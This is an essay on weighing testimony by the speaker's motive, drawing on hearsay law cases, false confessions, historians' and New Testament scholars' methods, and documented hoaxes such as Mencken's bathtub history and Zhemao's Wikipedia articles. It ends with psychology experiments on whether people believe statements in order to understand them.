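In 1957 the clock tower of the courthouse in Selma, Alabama, collapsed. The county found charred timber in the wreckage and told its insurers that lightning had struck the tower. The insurers blamed weak construction, and to explain the charring they produced a 1901 local newspaper article about a fire in the courthouse during its construction. In *Dallas County v. Commercial Union* (1961), a federal appeals court held that the jury could consider the article. The court reasoned that the reporter had no motive to invent a fire, and that in a small town a false report would have embarrassed him and his newspaper.

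The article was hearsay. The Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) define hearsay as a statement that the speaker did not make while testifying at the current trial, and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. American courts generally exclude hearsay because the speaker was not under oath, the jury could not watch him and the other side could not cross-examine him. Watching him may help less than lawyers have supposed, because people are bad at spotting liars. But the rules make many exceptions for statements made in circumstances that suggest they are true, and several of these exceptions depend on motive.

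*Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) reprints the drafting committee's notes explaining the exceptions to the hearsay rule. One exception covers what patients say to get medical treatment, because a patient who wants the right treatment has a strong motive to be truthful. It would cover a patient's statement that a car hit him, but ordinarily not his statement that the car ran a red light. The doctor doesn't need to know about the light, and the patient may be planning to sue the driver.

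### Admissions that hurt the speaker

Rule 804(b)(3) allows a court to admit a statement against interest, meaning one so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The speaker must be unavailable, for example because he has died or refuses to testify. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs clear support from other circumstances. Since December 2024, the rule has required judges to consider any evidence that supports or undermines the statement when they assess this.

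The test addresses a speaker's sincerity but not his competence. A shopkeeper who admits owing a supplier £500 is presumably sincere, but he may have misread his accounts.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A deputy sheriff stopped a rental car driven by Reginald Harris and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in it. Harris told a federal agent that the cocaine belonged to a man named Williamson and that he was supposed to leave it in a particular dumpster. When the agent began arranging a delivery that police would watch, Harris admitted that he had made up the dumpster story. He now said that Williamson had been driving ahead of him in another car and had seen the police searching his. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the judge let the agent repeat his statements, reasoning that Harris had incriminated himself. The jury convicted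 Williamson.

The Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's decision upholding the conviction and sent the case back. It held that the exception covers only the particular remarks that incriminate the speaker, not the rest of the story told with them. Harris gave up his only real defence by admitting he knew about the cocaine, but he lost very little by saying it was Williamson's, and he might have hoped for a shorter sentence. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that one of the most effective ways to lie is to "mix falsehood with truth". For the same reason, a car dealer's admission that a car is scratched is poor evidence that he is telling the truth about its engine.

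Four of the nine justices would have excluded everything Harris said. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that the police had caught him with enough cocaine to send him to prison for at least 12 years, and that denying all knowledge of it would probably have failed. His confession therefore did him little harm, and he used it to present himself as a minor figure. Three other justices would have admitted more than O'Connor would, including neutral remarks made alongside a confession. All nine accepted that people rarely make damaging statements they believe to be false, but they disagreed about which of Harris's statements were damaging.

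Lower courts have made the mistake that O'Connor warned against. In *Lilly v. Virginia* (1999), Mark Lilly had admitted to stealing but told police that his brother had committed the murder. According to the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, Virginia's highest court considered his statements reliable partly because he knew he was implicating himself in many crimes. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision.

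### Routine records and a railway accident

Rule 803(6) lets courts admit records that a business or other organisation routinely makes. Someone must have made the record at about the time of the event, using information from a person who knew about it. The other side can keep the record out by showing that the source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence, gave three reasons for trusting routine business records. A clerk who makes entries every day develops a habit of accuracy. The people who deal with the business will probably notice a false entry, and an employer may punish the clerk for one. The English Chief Justice Tindal had given a simpler reason in the case of a clerk with no interest in making a false entry: "it is easier to state what is true than what is false". Sperber and colleagues make much the same point in a footnote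 about truth being easier to manage.

The best-known dispute over this exception began on Christmas Day in 1940, when a train hit a car at a crossing in Massachusetts, severely injuring the driver, Hoffman, and killing his wife. Hoffman sued the railway, alleging that the train had no proper headlight and had given no warning by bell or whistle. Two days after the accident, the engineer driving the train had given a signed statement to a railway official. He died before the trial, so the railway tried to put the statement before the jury, arguing that it was a routine record because the company regularly took such statements. The trial judge excluded it, and the jury awarded Hoffman about $34,000.

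The railway appealed and lost. In *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), Judge Jerome Frank of the Second Circuit wrote that courts had trusted routine records only where the person supplying the information had no especially strong motive to misrepresent it. The engineer had such a motive, and his employer was unlikely to punish him for an account that helped the company. Frank compared the engineer's statement to the reports that sailors file after losing a ship. An earlier judge had complained that the waves in those reports "are almost always mountain high".

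Frank also discussed two streetcar cases. In one, the court admitted a conductor's trip report to help settle whether a woman had been on board. In the other, the court refused to admit a conductor's accident report, although company rules required him to write it. Both conductors wrote their reports as part of their jobs, but only the second had reason to expect a lawsuit over what he wrote.

In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the engineer's statement was inadmissible but said much less about motive. Justice William Douglas wrote that a railway needs payrolls and bills of lading to operate, whereas accident reports such as this one are mainly used "in litigating, not in railroading". He added that if the statement were admitted, any business could make its own accounts of accidents admissible just by collecting them regularly.

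Douglas may have had good reason to avoid Frank's approach. A judge who disagreed with Frank had objected that a test of motive could exclude almost any "grocer's account book." A grocer gains if a court believes his record that a customer owes him $40. The committee's notes confirm that courts had not traditionally excluded business records for being self-serving. Courts trust the grocer's book despite his motive because he faces pressure to be accurate that the engineer mostly did not. Customers complain about false debts, and a grocer who falsifies his accounts soon can't tell how his own shop is doing.

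### Before the motive arose

Lawyers often accuse a witness of making up a story for some recent reason, and the other side may want to reply that the witness told the same story earlier. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the timing of that earlier account matters.

Tome was divorced and had custody of his young daughter for most of the year. Prosecutors charged him with sexually abusing her. His lawyers argued that the girl had invented the accusation so that she could live with her mother. The prosecution then called six witnesses, who repeated what the girl had told them before the trial. But she had made all these statements after her alleged motive to lie would have arisen.

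The Court held, by five votes to four, that the trial judge should not have admitted the statements for this purpose. The Justice Department's brief in a later case, *Prieto v. United States*, quotes the rule that an earlier consistent statement is admissible if the witness made it before the alleged "fabrication, influence, or motive came into being". The girl's wish to leave her father could not explain an accusation she made before she had any reason to leave, but if she already wanted to leave, she might have told the same falsehood six times.

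Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the rule too rigid. A statement made after a motive arose can still be persuasive, for example if the speaker had a much stronger motive to tell the truth at the time. The rule also requires judges to decide when a motive arose, which can be hard. In *Prieto*, the defence argued that a witness, Palacios, already had a motive to fabricate before he made the statement prosecutors wanted to use. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) approved changes to the rule, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but did not change the words about motive.

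An early statement rules out only motives that arose after it was made. If an employee accused his manager of theft before they quarrelled over a promotion, the quarrel did not motivate the accusation, but he may already have wanted the manager's job.

### Confessions by innocent people

Some people deliberately make false confessions, even though few statements seem more clearly against a speaker's interest than a confession to murder. These cases contradict a legal treatise, quoted in a report by the New Jersey Courts, that gives the strongest form of the argument for trusting statements against interest. It says that people never knowingly say something that would harm them "unless it were true".

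Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (2025), summarise three databases of people who were convicted and later cleared:

| Database | Cases | Share with a false confession | Share in homicide cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence Project | Americans cleared by DNA tests | Nearly 30% | 61% |
| National Registry of Exonerations | More than 3,600 Americans cleared by any means since 1989 | 13% | 23% |
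| European Registry of Exonerations | 136 people in 20 countries | 37% | Up to 52% |

The Innocence Project's figure is higher than the National Registry's partly because it includes cases in which a co-defendant's false confession implicated the innocent person.

These percentages do not measure how often confessions are false. A database of wrongful convictions leaves out the guilty people who confessed, so it could contain hundreds of false confessions even if nearly all confessions were true. It also leaves out undiscovered false confessions and those of people cleared before trial. Kassin and colleagues say nobody can calculate the true rate.

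The evidence that these confessions were false is often very strong. In 1819 a court in Vermont sentenced two brothers to death for killing their sister's husband. Both had confessed, but the husband turned up alive in another state before one brother was due to hang. In other cases, investigators showed that the person who confessed had been somewhere else, found the real culprit, or used DNA to rule that person out.

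Some people confess falsely without any pressure from the police. About 200 people claimed to have kidnapped the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son in 1932. Some false confessors want fame, but Kassin and colleagues think the most common motive may be to protect someone else. In one study, 17 per cent of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they did so to protect another person. A detective who considers only what a confessor stands to lose will overlook these motives.

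Interrogation can also create a motive to confess. Under the Reid technique, the most influential method in the United States, the interrogator tries to make denial more stressful and confession less so. He says he is certain of the suspect's guilt, rejects every denial and may present false evidence. He also suggests excuses for the crime, then offers a choice between two explanations that both assume the suspect did it, such as that he is a cold-blooded killer or that it was an accident.

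Suppose a tired 16-year-old has spent ten hours in an interview room. He signs a confession because he believes he can then go home and sort out the mistake tomorrow. A juror who later reads it sees that it could send him to prison for twenty years, and can't imagine why he would sign it unless it were true. Kassin and colleagues report that real suspects have confessed to get sleep, a phone call or permission to go home. They also cite research showing that people generally give immediate outcomes more weight than distant ones, especially when they are young or under stress. During the Salem witch trials of 1692, confessing was safer even in the long run. Fifty-five of the accused confessed, while the authorities executed 19 people who did not.

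A few innocent suspects come to believe that they are guilty. In 1973 Peter Reilly, who was 18, found his mother dying. Police questioned him for hours and told him that he had failed a lie-detector test, which they said was infallible. He began to doubt his memory, said "it really looks like I did it", and later described cutting her throat. By the time he confessed, Reilly had no motive to deceive anyone. His confession was sincere but false, so testing whether he believed it would not have exposed the error.

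Requiring other evidence is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a confession can influence witnesses and forensic examiners who hear about it, as Kassin and colleagues warn. A fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed may see a match in a blurred print, and the jury will then think that two independent pieces of evidence agree. The researchers recommend keeping confessions from examiners and recording whole interrogations. About 30 American states now require recordings for at least some crimes. A full recording shows jurors what a suspect was offered or threatened with. Without that information, they can mistake a false confession for a true admission against the suspect's own interest. In the experiments described earlier, people also believed false confessions because they could see no reason for anyone to make them.

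### Evidence that nobody meant to leave

Historians can't cross-examine anyone they study, so all their written evidence would be hearsay in court. In *The Historian's Craft*, unfinished at his death in 1944, the French historian Marc Bloch distinguished sources that people wrote to inform later readers, such as memoirs and chronicles, from evidence they left without meaning to. He approved of historians' growing reliance on the second kind, which he described as the testimony of witnesses in spite of themselves.

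One of his examples was prehistoric lakeside people who threw their kitchen waste into the water to keep their huts clean, with no idea that archaeologists would one day work out their diet from it. He also thought that historians could learn from a dishonest book by studying details its author wasn't trying to prove. Most early medieval lives of saints, in his view, contain little reliable information about the saints. But a monk who invents a miracle at a mill may describe correctly how people ground their corn, because he has no reason to get it wrong and his first readers knew what a mill looked like.

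The example of the monk's mill closely resembles that of the newspaper's bridge. It is also a reason against rejecting everything in a source, as Crichton wanted to do with newspapers, just because its main claim is false.

Bloch knew that documents written for practical purposes could lie. He mentioned forged papal decrees and untruthful business letters, and claimed only that their writers had not meant to deceive later generations. But such lies can still mislead historians. A farmer who harvested sixty sacks and reported forty to the tithe collector did not care what historians would think, but a historian who trusts the tithe records will still underestimate the harvest. Historians have to ask who was meant to read a document and what the writer wanted from that reader, as Frank did with the engineer's report. Kitchen waste is safer in this respect because the people who threw it away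 were not trying to communicate anything.

### The criterion of embarrassment

Scholars of the New Testament use a version of the rule about statements against interest, called the criterion of embarrassment. They reason that early Christians are unlikely to have invented stories that made Jesus look bad or caused difficulties for their own teaching. John P. Meier, a Catholic priest and historian, gave the criterion a prominent place in *A Marginal Jew*, his study of the historical Jesus.

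His main example was the baptism of Jesus. In Mark's Gospel, which most scholars think is the earliest, John the Baptist offers a baptism of repentance for the forgiveness of sins, and Jesus receives it. That was awkward for people who believed that Jesus had no sins and was greater than John. Later writers seem to have noticed the problem, because in Matthew's Gospel John protests that Jesus ought to be baptising him, and the Gospel of John doesn't describe the baptism at all. Most historians accept that the baptism happened.

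The later gospels' changes to the story of Jesus's baptism give historians some evidence of embarrassment besides a modern reader's guess. But they show only that later writers were embarrassed. Mark tells the story without apology, and may have seen it as the moment when God publicly chose Jesus. If so, he or his sources would have had a motive to invent it.

Meier himself warned that modern readers can misjudge what would have embarrassed an ancient author. In Mark, Jesus cries from the cross, "My God, my God, why have you forsaken me?" These words open Psalm 22, in which a suffering man goes on to praise God for rescuing him. A Christian who believed that Jesus had fulfilled the scriptures might have added them out of devotion, even though they sound like despair that no admirer would want to invent.

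A story can also embarrass one group while serving another. All four Gospels say that Peter, a leader of the early church, denied knowing Jesus. Peter's followers probably wouldn't have made that up, but his rivals might have. A preacher might also have found it useful for comforting Christians who had denied their faith under persecution. To apply the criterion, a historian has to know who first told a story and what that person wanted. Jurors who hear a confession at least know who made it, even if it is false, but historians of the Gospels mostly have to guess.

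An author could have left out a story that embarrassed him, so its survival needs explaining. Defenders of the criterion of embarrassment usually answer that the event was too well known to omit. That may be right, but then the argument depends on how many people knew about the event, and the author's discomfort is only a sign that many did. He may also have included the story because he believed it, having heard it from someone who invented it and was not embarrassed by it.

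### Why long use proves little

Lawyers have relied on some of these ideas for centuries, but that doesn't show that the ideas work. A judge who admits a dead man's statement rarely finds out whether it was true. He can't use the verdict to check, because the jury reached it partly by believing the statement. Courts also keep rules for reasons besides accuracy, such as fairness to a defendant who can't question his accuser.

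For generations, courts accepted statements against interest if they would cost the speaker money or property, but not if they could send him to prison or the gallows. In *Donnelly v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction although the jury had never heard that another man, by then dead, had reportedly confessed to the killing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that no statement could be more against a person's interest than a confession of murder. In its notes, the committee called the old position "indefensible in logic", but added that judges had feared defendants would invent confessions and attribute them to people who could no longer deny them.

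DNA testing let courts check confessions against evidence that did not depend on anyone's word, which they had mostly been unable to do before. It revealed errors that long experience had not. New Testament scholars can compare the Gospels with one another, but nobody can independently establish which embarrassing stories are true, so nobody can count how often the criterion of embarrassment picks out true ones.

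The case for trusting business records is stronger, because people outside the courts have risked their own money on them. A merchant whose books list 200 barrels of flour will find out at the next stocktaking if he has only 150.

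## False claims that nobody seemed to profit from

Nobody routinely checks claims about the history of the bathtub. On 28 December 1917 the American journalist H. L. Mencken published an account of that history in the New York Evening Mail, and he had invented nearly all of it.

In an article reprinted in Jason Colavito's *H. L. Mencken*, Mencken wrote that Adam Thompson, a Cincinnati cotton and grain dealer, had installed the first American bathtub on 20 December 1842. He said it was mahogany with a lead lining and weighed about 1,750 pounds. He also wrote that doctors called bathtubs dangerous and that Boston made bathing unlawful except on medical advice, but that opposition collapsed after President Millard Fillmore put a tub in the White House.

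Mencken confessed in the Chicago Tribune on 23 May 1926 that he had meant the article as a joke to relieve the strain of the war, according to Appalachian History (2015). Readers had believed it, and some offered him corroboration. Chiropractors cited the story to show how stupid doctors were, and doctors cited it to show how far hygiene had advanced. Mencken had found it in learned journals and standard reference works, and said nobody had questioned it before he did.

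Much of this rests on the word of Mencken, who was admitting that he made things up for fun. But American Heritage names others who believed the story. Fairfax Downey took most of his 1926 history of the bathtub from it, and five years later it appeared in the Baltimore Evening Sun, where Mencken worked. American Heritage also printed the story and had to retract it. President Harry Truman told it to White House visitors, and a 1950 New Yorker profile, quoted in The Middlebury Campus (2010), said he "seemed reluctant to let go of his belief".

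Mencken mixed his inventions with facts that anyone could look up. The writer P. J. Wingate, quoted by the Independent Institute, gives the example that Fillmore became president in 1850. A reader who checked that date would have trusted the rest of the article more. Mencken also remarked that hardly anyone had written about the subject, which gave readers an explanation for finding nothing about it elsewhere.

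If Mencken wanted readers to see the joke, he had no motive to deceive them, since belief would spoil it. Colavito adds that Mencken also claimed to be testing readers' gullibility, in which case he did want some of them to believe him. Many of the people who repeated the story had plainer motives, though they didn't have to make it up. The chiropractors wanted evidence for their arguments, and Cincinnati's boosters liked to boast that the bathtub industry had started in their town.

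### A silver mine in Kashin

A woman who contributed to the Chinese-language Wikipedia under the name Zhemao seems to have cared more about standing than amusement. Between 2012 and 2022 she wrote more than 200 interlinked articles on Russian history, mostly medieval, that mixed real places and people with invented events. One described an invented silver mine at the real town of Kashin, down to the composition of the soil. Her longest article, nearly the length of a novel, covered three imaginary Tatar uprisings.

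She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to make it look as though people agreed with her. Other editors checked that her articles cited sources and contained no obvious plagiarism, but not whether the sources, many of them obscure, supported what she had written. One veteran editor gave her an award in early 2022.

A few months later a Chinese novelist, Yifan, read about the silver mine while researching a book. He noticed that the Russian Wikipedia had much shorter articles on these subjects or none at all. A reference for medieval mining techniques was to an article about modern automated mining. He asked Russian speakers to look up other references, and they found that some of the cited pages or editions did not exist. He published his findings in June 2022, and volunteers deleted most of her articles that month.

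Zhemao apologised and said she was a housewife, fluent in neither Russian nor English, who had used her imagination to fill the gaps in machine translations. She then needed more articles to support the earlier ones, and she blamed loneliness for the extra accounts. She may have begun with no motive to deceive beyond the pleasure of writing, but she soon had a strong one, to avoid being found out. Her readers could not have known about it. Yifan caught her because he wanted to use the mine in a novel and so cared about the details.

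### Errors without a liar

A false claim can also spread when everyone who repeats it is sincere. Scientists have often explained spinach's reputation for being rich in iron with a story about a misplaced decimal point, but there is no evidence that anyone misplaced one. According to the story, chemists in the 1890s made the iron content look ten times too high, and German chemists discovered the mistake in the 1930s. The reputation is still undeserved, because spinach does not contain significantly more iron than other green vegetables.

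Mike Sutton, a criminologist, looked for the original error in 2010 and couldn't find it. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), the citations don't lead to an original source, and the names of the German chemists change from one version to the next. Sutton thinks the high nineteenth-century figures had other causes, such as contamination or confusion between fresh and dried spinach.

*Academic Urban Legends* (2014), by the Norwegian researcher Ole Bjørn Rekdal, traces how the story probably spread. skybrian quotes it at length in *Academic urban legends about spinach and iron*. In 1972 Arnold Bender suggested that there "appears to have been" a decimal error. In 1981 T. J. Hamblin stated it as fact in the British Medical Journal, without giving a source. A year later Bender also stated it as fact, but dated it two decades earlier than Hamblin had. Other writers then copied the story,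 and often each other's references.

Rekdal points out that copied statements look like independent confirmations. Suppose a report of the decimal error is three times as likely if the error happened as if it didn't. Five reports would multiply a reader's odds that it happened by 3⁵, or 243, if each author had examined the original records, but only by three if all five had copied Hamblin. Locke told readers to count the witnesses, but this claim may have had only one source, Hamblin, who had no first-hand knowledge of it.

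There may be a real decimal error behind the story. A blog post, *The wrong old narrative*, identifies one in a 1939 article in *Science*, but that error involved dried peas and beans. The blogger suggests that Bender misremembered it as spinach, which is plausible but would be hard to confirm.

In another case, one of the people responsible for an error helped to trace it. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) investigated the claim that lichens dominate 8 per cent of the Earth's land. Vernon Ahmadjian, a leading expert on lichens, gave this figure in a 1974 seminar without citing a source. Larson, then a graduate student, heard it there. He repeated it at a conference in 1986 and in print in 1987, but forgot to credit Ahmadjian. In 1995 Ahmadjian published the figure and cited Larson for it, apparently unaware that Larson had got it from him.

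Drotos and colleagues found the figure in 76 academic papers and 37 popular articles and websites. Seventeen of the papers had changed the number, and at least 18 had replaced "dominated" with another idea, such as the area lichens cover. Nobody has ever measured the figure. Drotos and colleagues think the students in 1974 accepted it because 8 per cent sounded plausible, whereas 0.8 or 80 per cent would not have.

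Ahmadjian and Larson were more like people making a guess than people with something to sell, but they weren't entirely disinterested. Both used the figure to argue that biologists neglected lichens, and a larger number made that argument stronger.

Citation errors are common, but their rate varies. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* found that 70 per cent of the citations of one paper on folic acid were inaccurate, compared with 12.3 per cent for 19 other papers from the same laboratory. It also mentions an estimate of 25 per cent for medical journals.

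### Joke answers in surveys

Some people enjoy giving silly answers to surveys, which can mislead the public about what other people believe. Lopez and Hillygus (2018), in *Why So Serious?*, call these respondents "survey trolls" and connect them with misinformation. Undark (2024) mentions a YouGov poll in which a third of young millennials said they were not sure that the Earth is round. Readers may see no reason to doubt such answers, because people gain nothing by giving them in an anonymous poll.

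Trolls distort survey figures most when a belief is rare. Suppose 10 people in a survey of 1,000 really think the Earth is flat, and 4 per cent of the others say so as a joke. That adds about 40 people, so the poll will show 5 per cent of the public as flat-Earthers when the true figure is 1 per cent. If half the respondents held a belief, the same share of jokers among the rest would raise the figure only from 50 per cent to 52.

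Joking alone is unlikely to explain a figure as high as a third. To save time, some respondents may have clicked through the questions without reading them, with no intention of deceiving anyone. Others may really have been unsure.

### Who gains by checking

People often have nothing to gain by checking a claim that nobody had an incentive to fabricate. Mencken said that digging out the true history of the bathtub would be "a dreadful job" and would probably produce only "a string of banalities". Suppose checking the story would take £500 worth of somebody's time. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it is false, and believing a false version would do each reader 10p worth of harm, each reader's expected loss is a penny. No reader should spend £500 to avoid that. But the expected loss for 100,000 readers together is £1,000, so they would benefit from sharing the cost of checking if anyone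 could organise it.

Authors who cite a convenient fact are in a similar position. An author who spends a day tracing the spinach story will at best delete a sentence from her introduction. In an interview for Science Norway's *Junk science and urban legends in academic journals*, Rekdal blames poor use of sources on the pressure to publish and argues that journals should react more strongly to it.

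Political claims attract people who want to prove them wrong. If a minister says that the government has built 50,000 homes, the opposition will happily pay someone to count them. This partly makes up for the minister's motive to exaggerate, as some invented figures show:

| Out of 1,000 claims of each kind | Nobody gains by faking them | Contested political claims |
|---|---|---|
| True | 950 | 800 |
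| False | 50 | 200 |
| False claims that somebody exposes | 5 | 140 |
| Share of the remaining claims that are false | 4.5% | 7% |

The political claims start out four times as likely to be false as the uncontested ones, but those that survive scrutiny are only about one and a half times as likely. This helps only a reader who waits for the opposition to check the claim, hears the result and believes it. When the minister first makes the claim, it still has a 20 per cent chance of being false. But a disputed claim that has survived ten years of attacks may deserve more trust than a curious fact that has been in print for a century without anyone checking it.

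The stated length of a bridge is safer to trust than the story of Adam Thompson's bathtub, because people rely on the length for practical work and nobody had to rely on the story that way. If a 480-metre bridge is listed as 840 metres long, a contractor who orders railing for it will soon discover the error.

### The reward for being interesting

People also gain attention by saying something surprising, and a listener looking for money or politics behind a claim can easily miss this. Sacha Altay, Emma de Araujo and Hugo Mercier studied a related motive in three experiments with 904 participants, published in 2022. They showed participants true and fake news stories and asked how accurate they thought each one was, how interesting it would be if true, and how willing they would be to share it.

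The researchers call the second of these "interestingness-if-true", which differs from how interesting a story actually is. News that a local pond contains a living dinosaur would be fascinating if true, but a reader who is sure it's false may find it tiresome. Participants were more willing to share stories they thought accurate and stories that would be interesting if true. They rated the fake stories as less accurate than the true ones but more interesting if true. Overall, they were still more willing to share true news.

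These experiments concern passing stories on rather than inventing them, and people may not share what they say they would. But even a modest preference for interesting stories can make falsehoods more common among the stories people hear. Suppose 5 per cent of the anecdotes in circulation are false, and people repeat the false ones four times as often because their inventors were free to make them more interesting. A listener will then hear 20 false anecdotes for every 95 true ones, so about 17 per cent of what she hears will be false. This could happen even if everyone who repeated an anecdote believed it.

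Newspapers have spread the false claim that baby rattlesnakes are more dangerous than adults, when adults are the more dangerous. *Are Baby Rattlesnakes More Dangerous than Adults?* (2026) examined newspaper stories from 1900 to 2026 and found that the claim became prominent in the 1970s, particularly in California. One short item, which said that a newborn rattlesnake has as much venom as a full-grown one, appeared in at least 19 newspapers on 21 May 1976 and in another 43 by the end of 1990. Editors presumably had no wish to mislead anyone about snakes, but a surprising sentence filled a small gap on a page better than an obvious one.

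The decimal point story probably spread partly because of the same preference. It is a better story than a mix-up between fresh and dried leaves, and it lets the teller correct a popular mistake. Stating the length of an ordinary bridge attracts little attention, so a reader has less reason to suspect that someone misstated it to get noticed. She might be more careful with a surprising claim about who built the bridge.

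### How many hoaxes last

People remember Mencken's bathtub hoax because it worked. Finding out how often hoaxes succeed requires counting the failures as well, so this one success doesn't establish his view that the hoax was typical and that most human knowledge came from similar frauds.

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, did this for the English-language Wikipedia. They collected 21,218 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. From November 2007, volunteers called patrollers had inspected new articles, usually within an hour. The researchers measured how long each hoax lasted between this inspection and the moment someone flagged it:

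| Time after inspection | Share of the hoaxes that editors had flagged |
|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | About 99% |

Editors flagged about 19,000 of the hoaxes almost immediately, and only about 200 lasted more than a year. Those that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, but 24 hoaxes received more than 10,000 views each.

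A hoax that got through its first day had an 18 per cent chance of lasting at least another year. This would make sense if patrollers check new articles closely and hardly anyone checks them again. The surviving hoaxes may also have been more convincing. Hoaxes with more daily readers tended to disappear a little sooner, but the relationship was weak, presumably because most readers don't check the articles they read.

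Kumar and colleagues also tested how well people could recognise hoaxes by reading them. They paired 64 successful hoaxes with real articles of similar length and appearance. Participants saw one of each and had to say which was the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They tended to suspect articles that were short or had few links to other Wikipedia pages, although the hoaxes in these pairs were if anything slightly longer.

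A computer program got 86 per cent of the same pairs right by using information that participants did not have, such as the author's previous edits and how often other articles had mentioned the subject. When the researchers restricted it to the appearance of the articles, it scored 47 per cent. When students described their courses, the judges who knew what the students stood to gain had a similar advantage.

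Zhemao could have been a hard case even for the program. She had edited for years, and her 200 articles mentioned one another's inventions.

Kumar and colleagues found that successful hoaxes were on average nearly twice as long as real articles. But *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023), which used a different and smaller set of hoaxes, found that most were about as long as comparable real articles or slightly shorter, and that they had fewer links to outside websites. Patrolling may also have become slower. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a paper on improving automatic detection, describes manual checks of article quality as typically backlogged.

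Kumar and colleagues did not know why people had written the hoaxes, so the survival figures do not measure how long motiveless falsehoods in particular last. Some hoaxers may have wanted money, and others wanted status, like the Glasgow call-centre worker who wrote an article presenting himself as a highly decorated army officer.

The figures also leave out undiscovered hoaxes. In May 2005, before patrolling began, an anonymous user in Australia added two sentences to Wikipedia about an invented Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens, probably a respelling of Jared Owens. The user cited no sources and was active for eleven minutes. At least one nonfiction book later listed Jar'Edo Wens as a real god. An editor spotted the hoax in November 2014, so a count of Wikipedia's hoaxes made that October would have missed it.

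## What accepting trivial falsehoods shows about credulity

Whoever listed Jar'Edo Wens in a book as a real god believed something false, and so did the doctors who cited Mencken's made-up history of the bathtub. But hardly anyone would expect a stranger to invent an obscure god, and the book's author lost little by being wrong. Such stories are therefore weaker evidence of public credulity than people often take them to be. Psychologists have made a similar case for credulity in the laboratory, using sentences whose truth matters even less to the participants.

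### Believing in order to understand

The seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought that people accept every idea as they understand it, and can reject it only afterwards. René Descartes thought they could understand an idea before deciding whether to believe it. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) compare the mind Spinoza described to a library that tags only its fiction, so that a new novel looks like non-fiction until the librarian tags it. Spinoza's theory can therefore be tested by interrupting people before they have time to reject a false statement, and seeing whether they take it to be true.

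In their first experiment, 35 students thought they were learning words of the Hopi language. A computer showed them sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the first noun was nonsense, and usually followed each with the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded just after this label appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they tried to remember which sentences were true:

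| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| True sentences remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False sentences remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

The interruption harmed the students' memory of what was false but not of what was true, as Spinoza's theory predicts. But each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the rise from 21 to 33 per cent amounts to only about eight answers out of 70.

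In the second experiment, students saw smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was real. When students were interrupted, the share of fake smiles they remembered correctly fell from 65 to 35 per cent, even when they had learned that a smile was fake before they saw it. In the third, students learned about an imaginary animal called a glark. After speed-reading a false sentence, such as one saying that glarks have brown fur, they were more likely to call it true about ten seconds later. They judged 75.5 per cent of these sentences correctly, compared with 83.1 per cent of false sentences they had not speed-read. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that human beings are "more gullible than they are suspicious".

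In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone used falsehoods that could affect a decision. Participants read two crime reports in which false statements were printed in red. The false statements made the crime sound worse in one report and excused it in the other. Some participants also had to watch for the number 5 among digits crossing the screen. According to Read the Sequences, these distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it sound worse. The other readers recommended 6.03 years and 7.03 years, respectively.

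### When it helps to know that something is false

A student who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still doesn't know what a twyrin is, so she has little reason to remember the correction. In 2005 Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov tested statements that are informative even when false. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* gives the example "Amy is liberal". Someone who learns that this is false can remember that Amy is conservative. Distraction did not make people mistake false statements of this kind for true ones.

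Hasson and his colleagues also tested whether people believe a statement before anyone tells them whether it is true (described in Peters, 2017, *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*). Participants saw a face with a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was an English word. They recognised "optimist" faster when the statement was labelled true than when it had no label. If understanding the statement were enough to make people believe it, the "true" label should have made no difference.

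Nonsense words also prevent people from using what they know. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, in *You don't have to believe*, gave participants claims about the real world, such as "Soft soap is edible". Distraction did not lead people to accept false claims on subjects they knew well. In another experiment, participants judged whether the last word of a short sentence was spelled correctly. They were slower and made more mistakes when the spelling was correct but the sentence was false, so they had apparently noticed the falsehood without trying to.

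Some of the apparent belief may have been guesswork. The students who learned about twyrins had no button for "I've forgotten", so anyone who remembered a sentence but not its label had to guess. They might have leaned towards "true", as Street thinks people usually do when unsure. Gilbert and colleagues reply that when students wrongly thought they remembered a new sentence, they called it false more often than true. But people may guess differently about a sentence they have really seen.

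Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, tested this explanation with 82 students, who watched silent clips of people talking and learned which of them were lying. Interrupting the students with a tone made those who had to choose between "truth" and "lie" lean towards "truth". It did not have this effect on students who could also answer "unsure", although they gave that answer only 10 per cent of the time.

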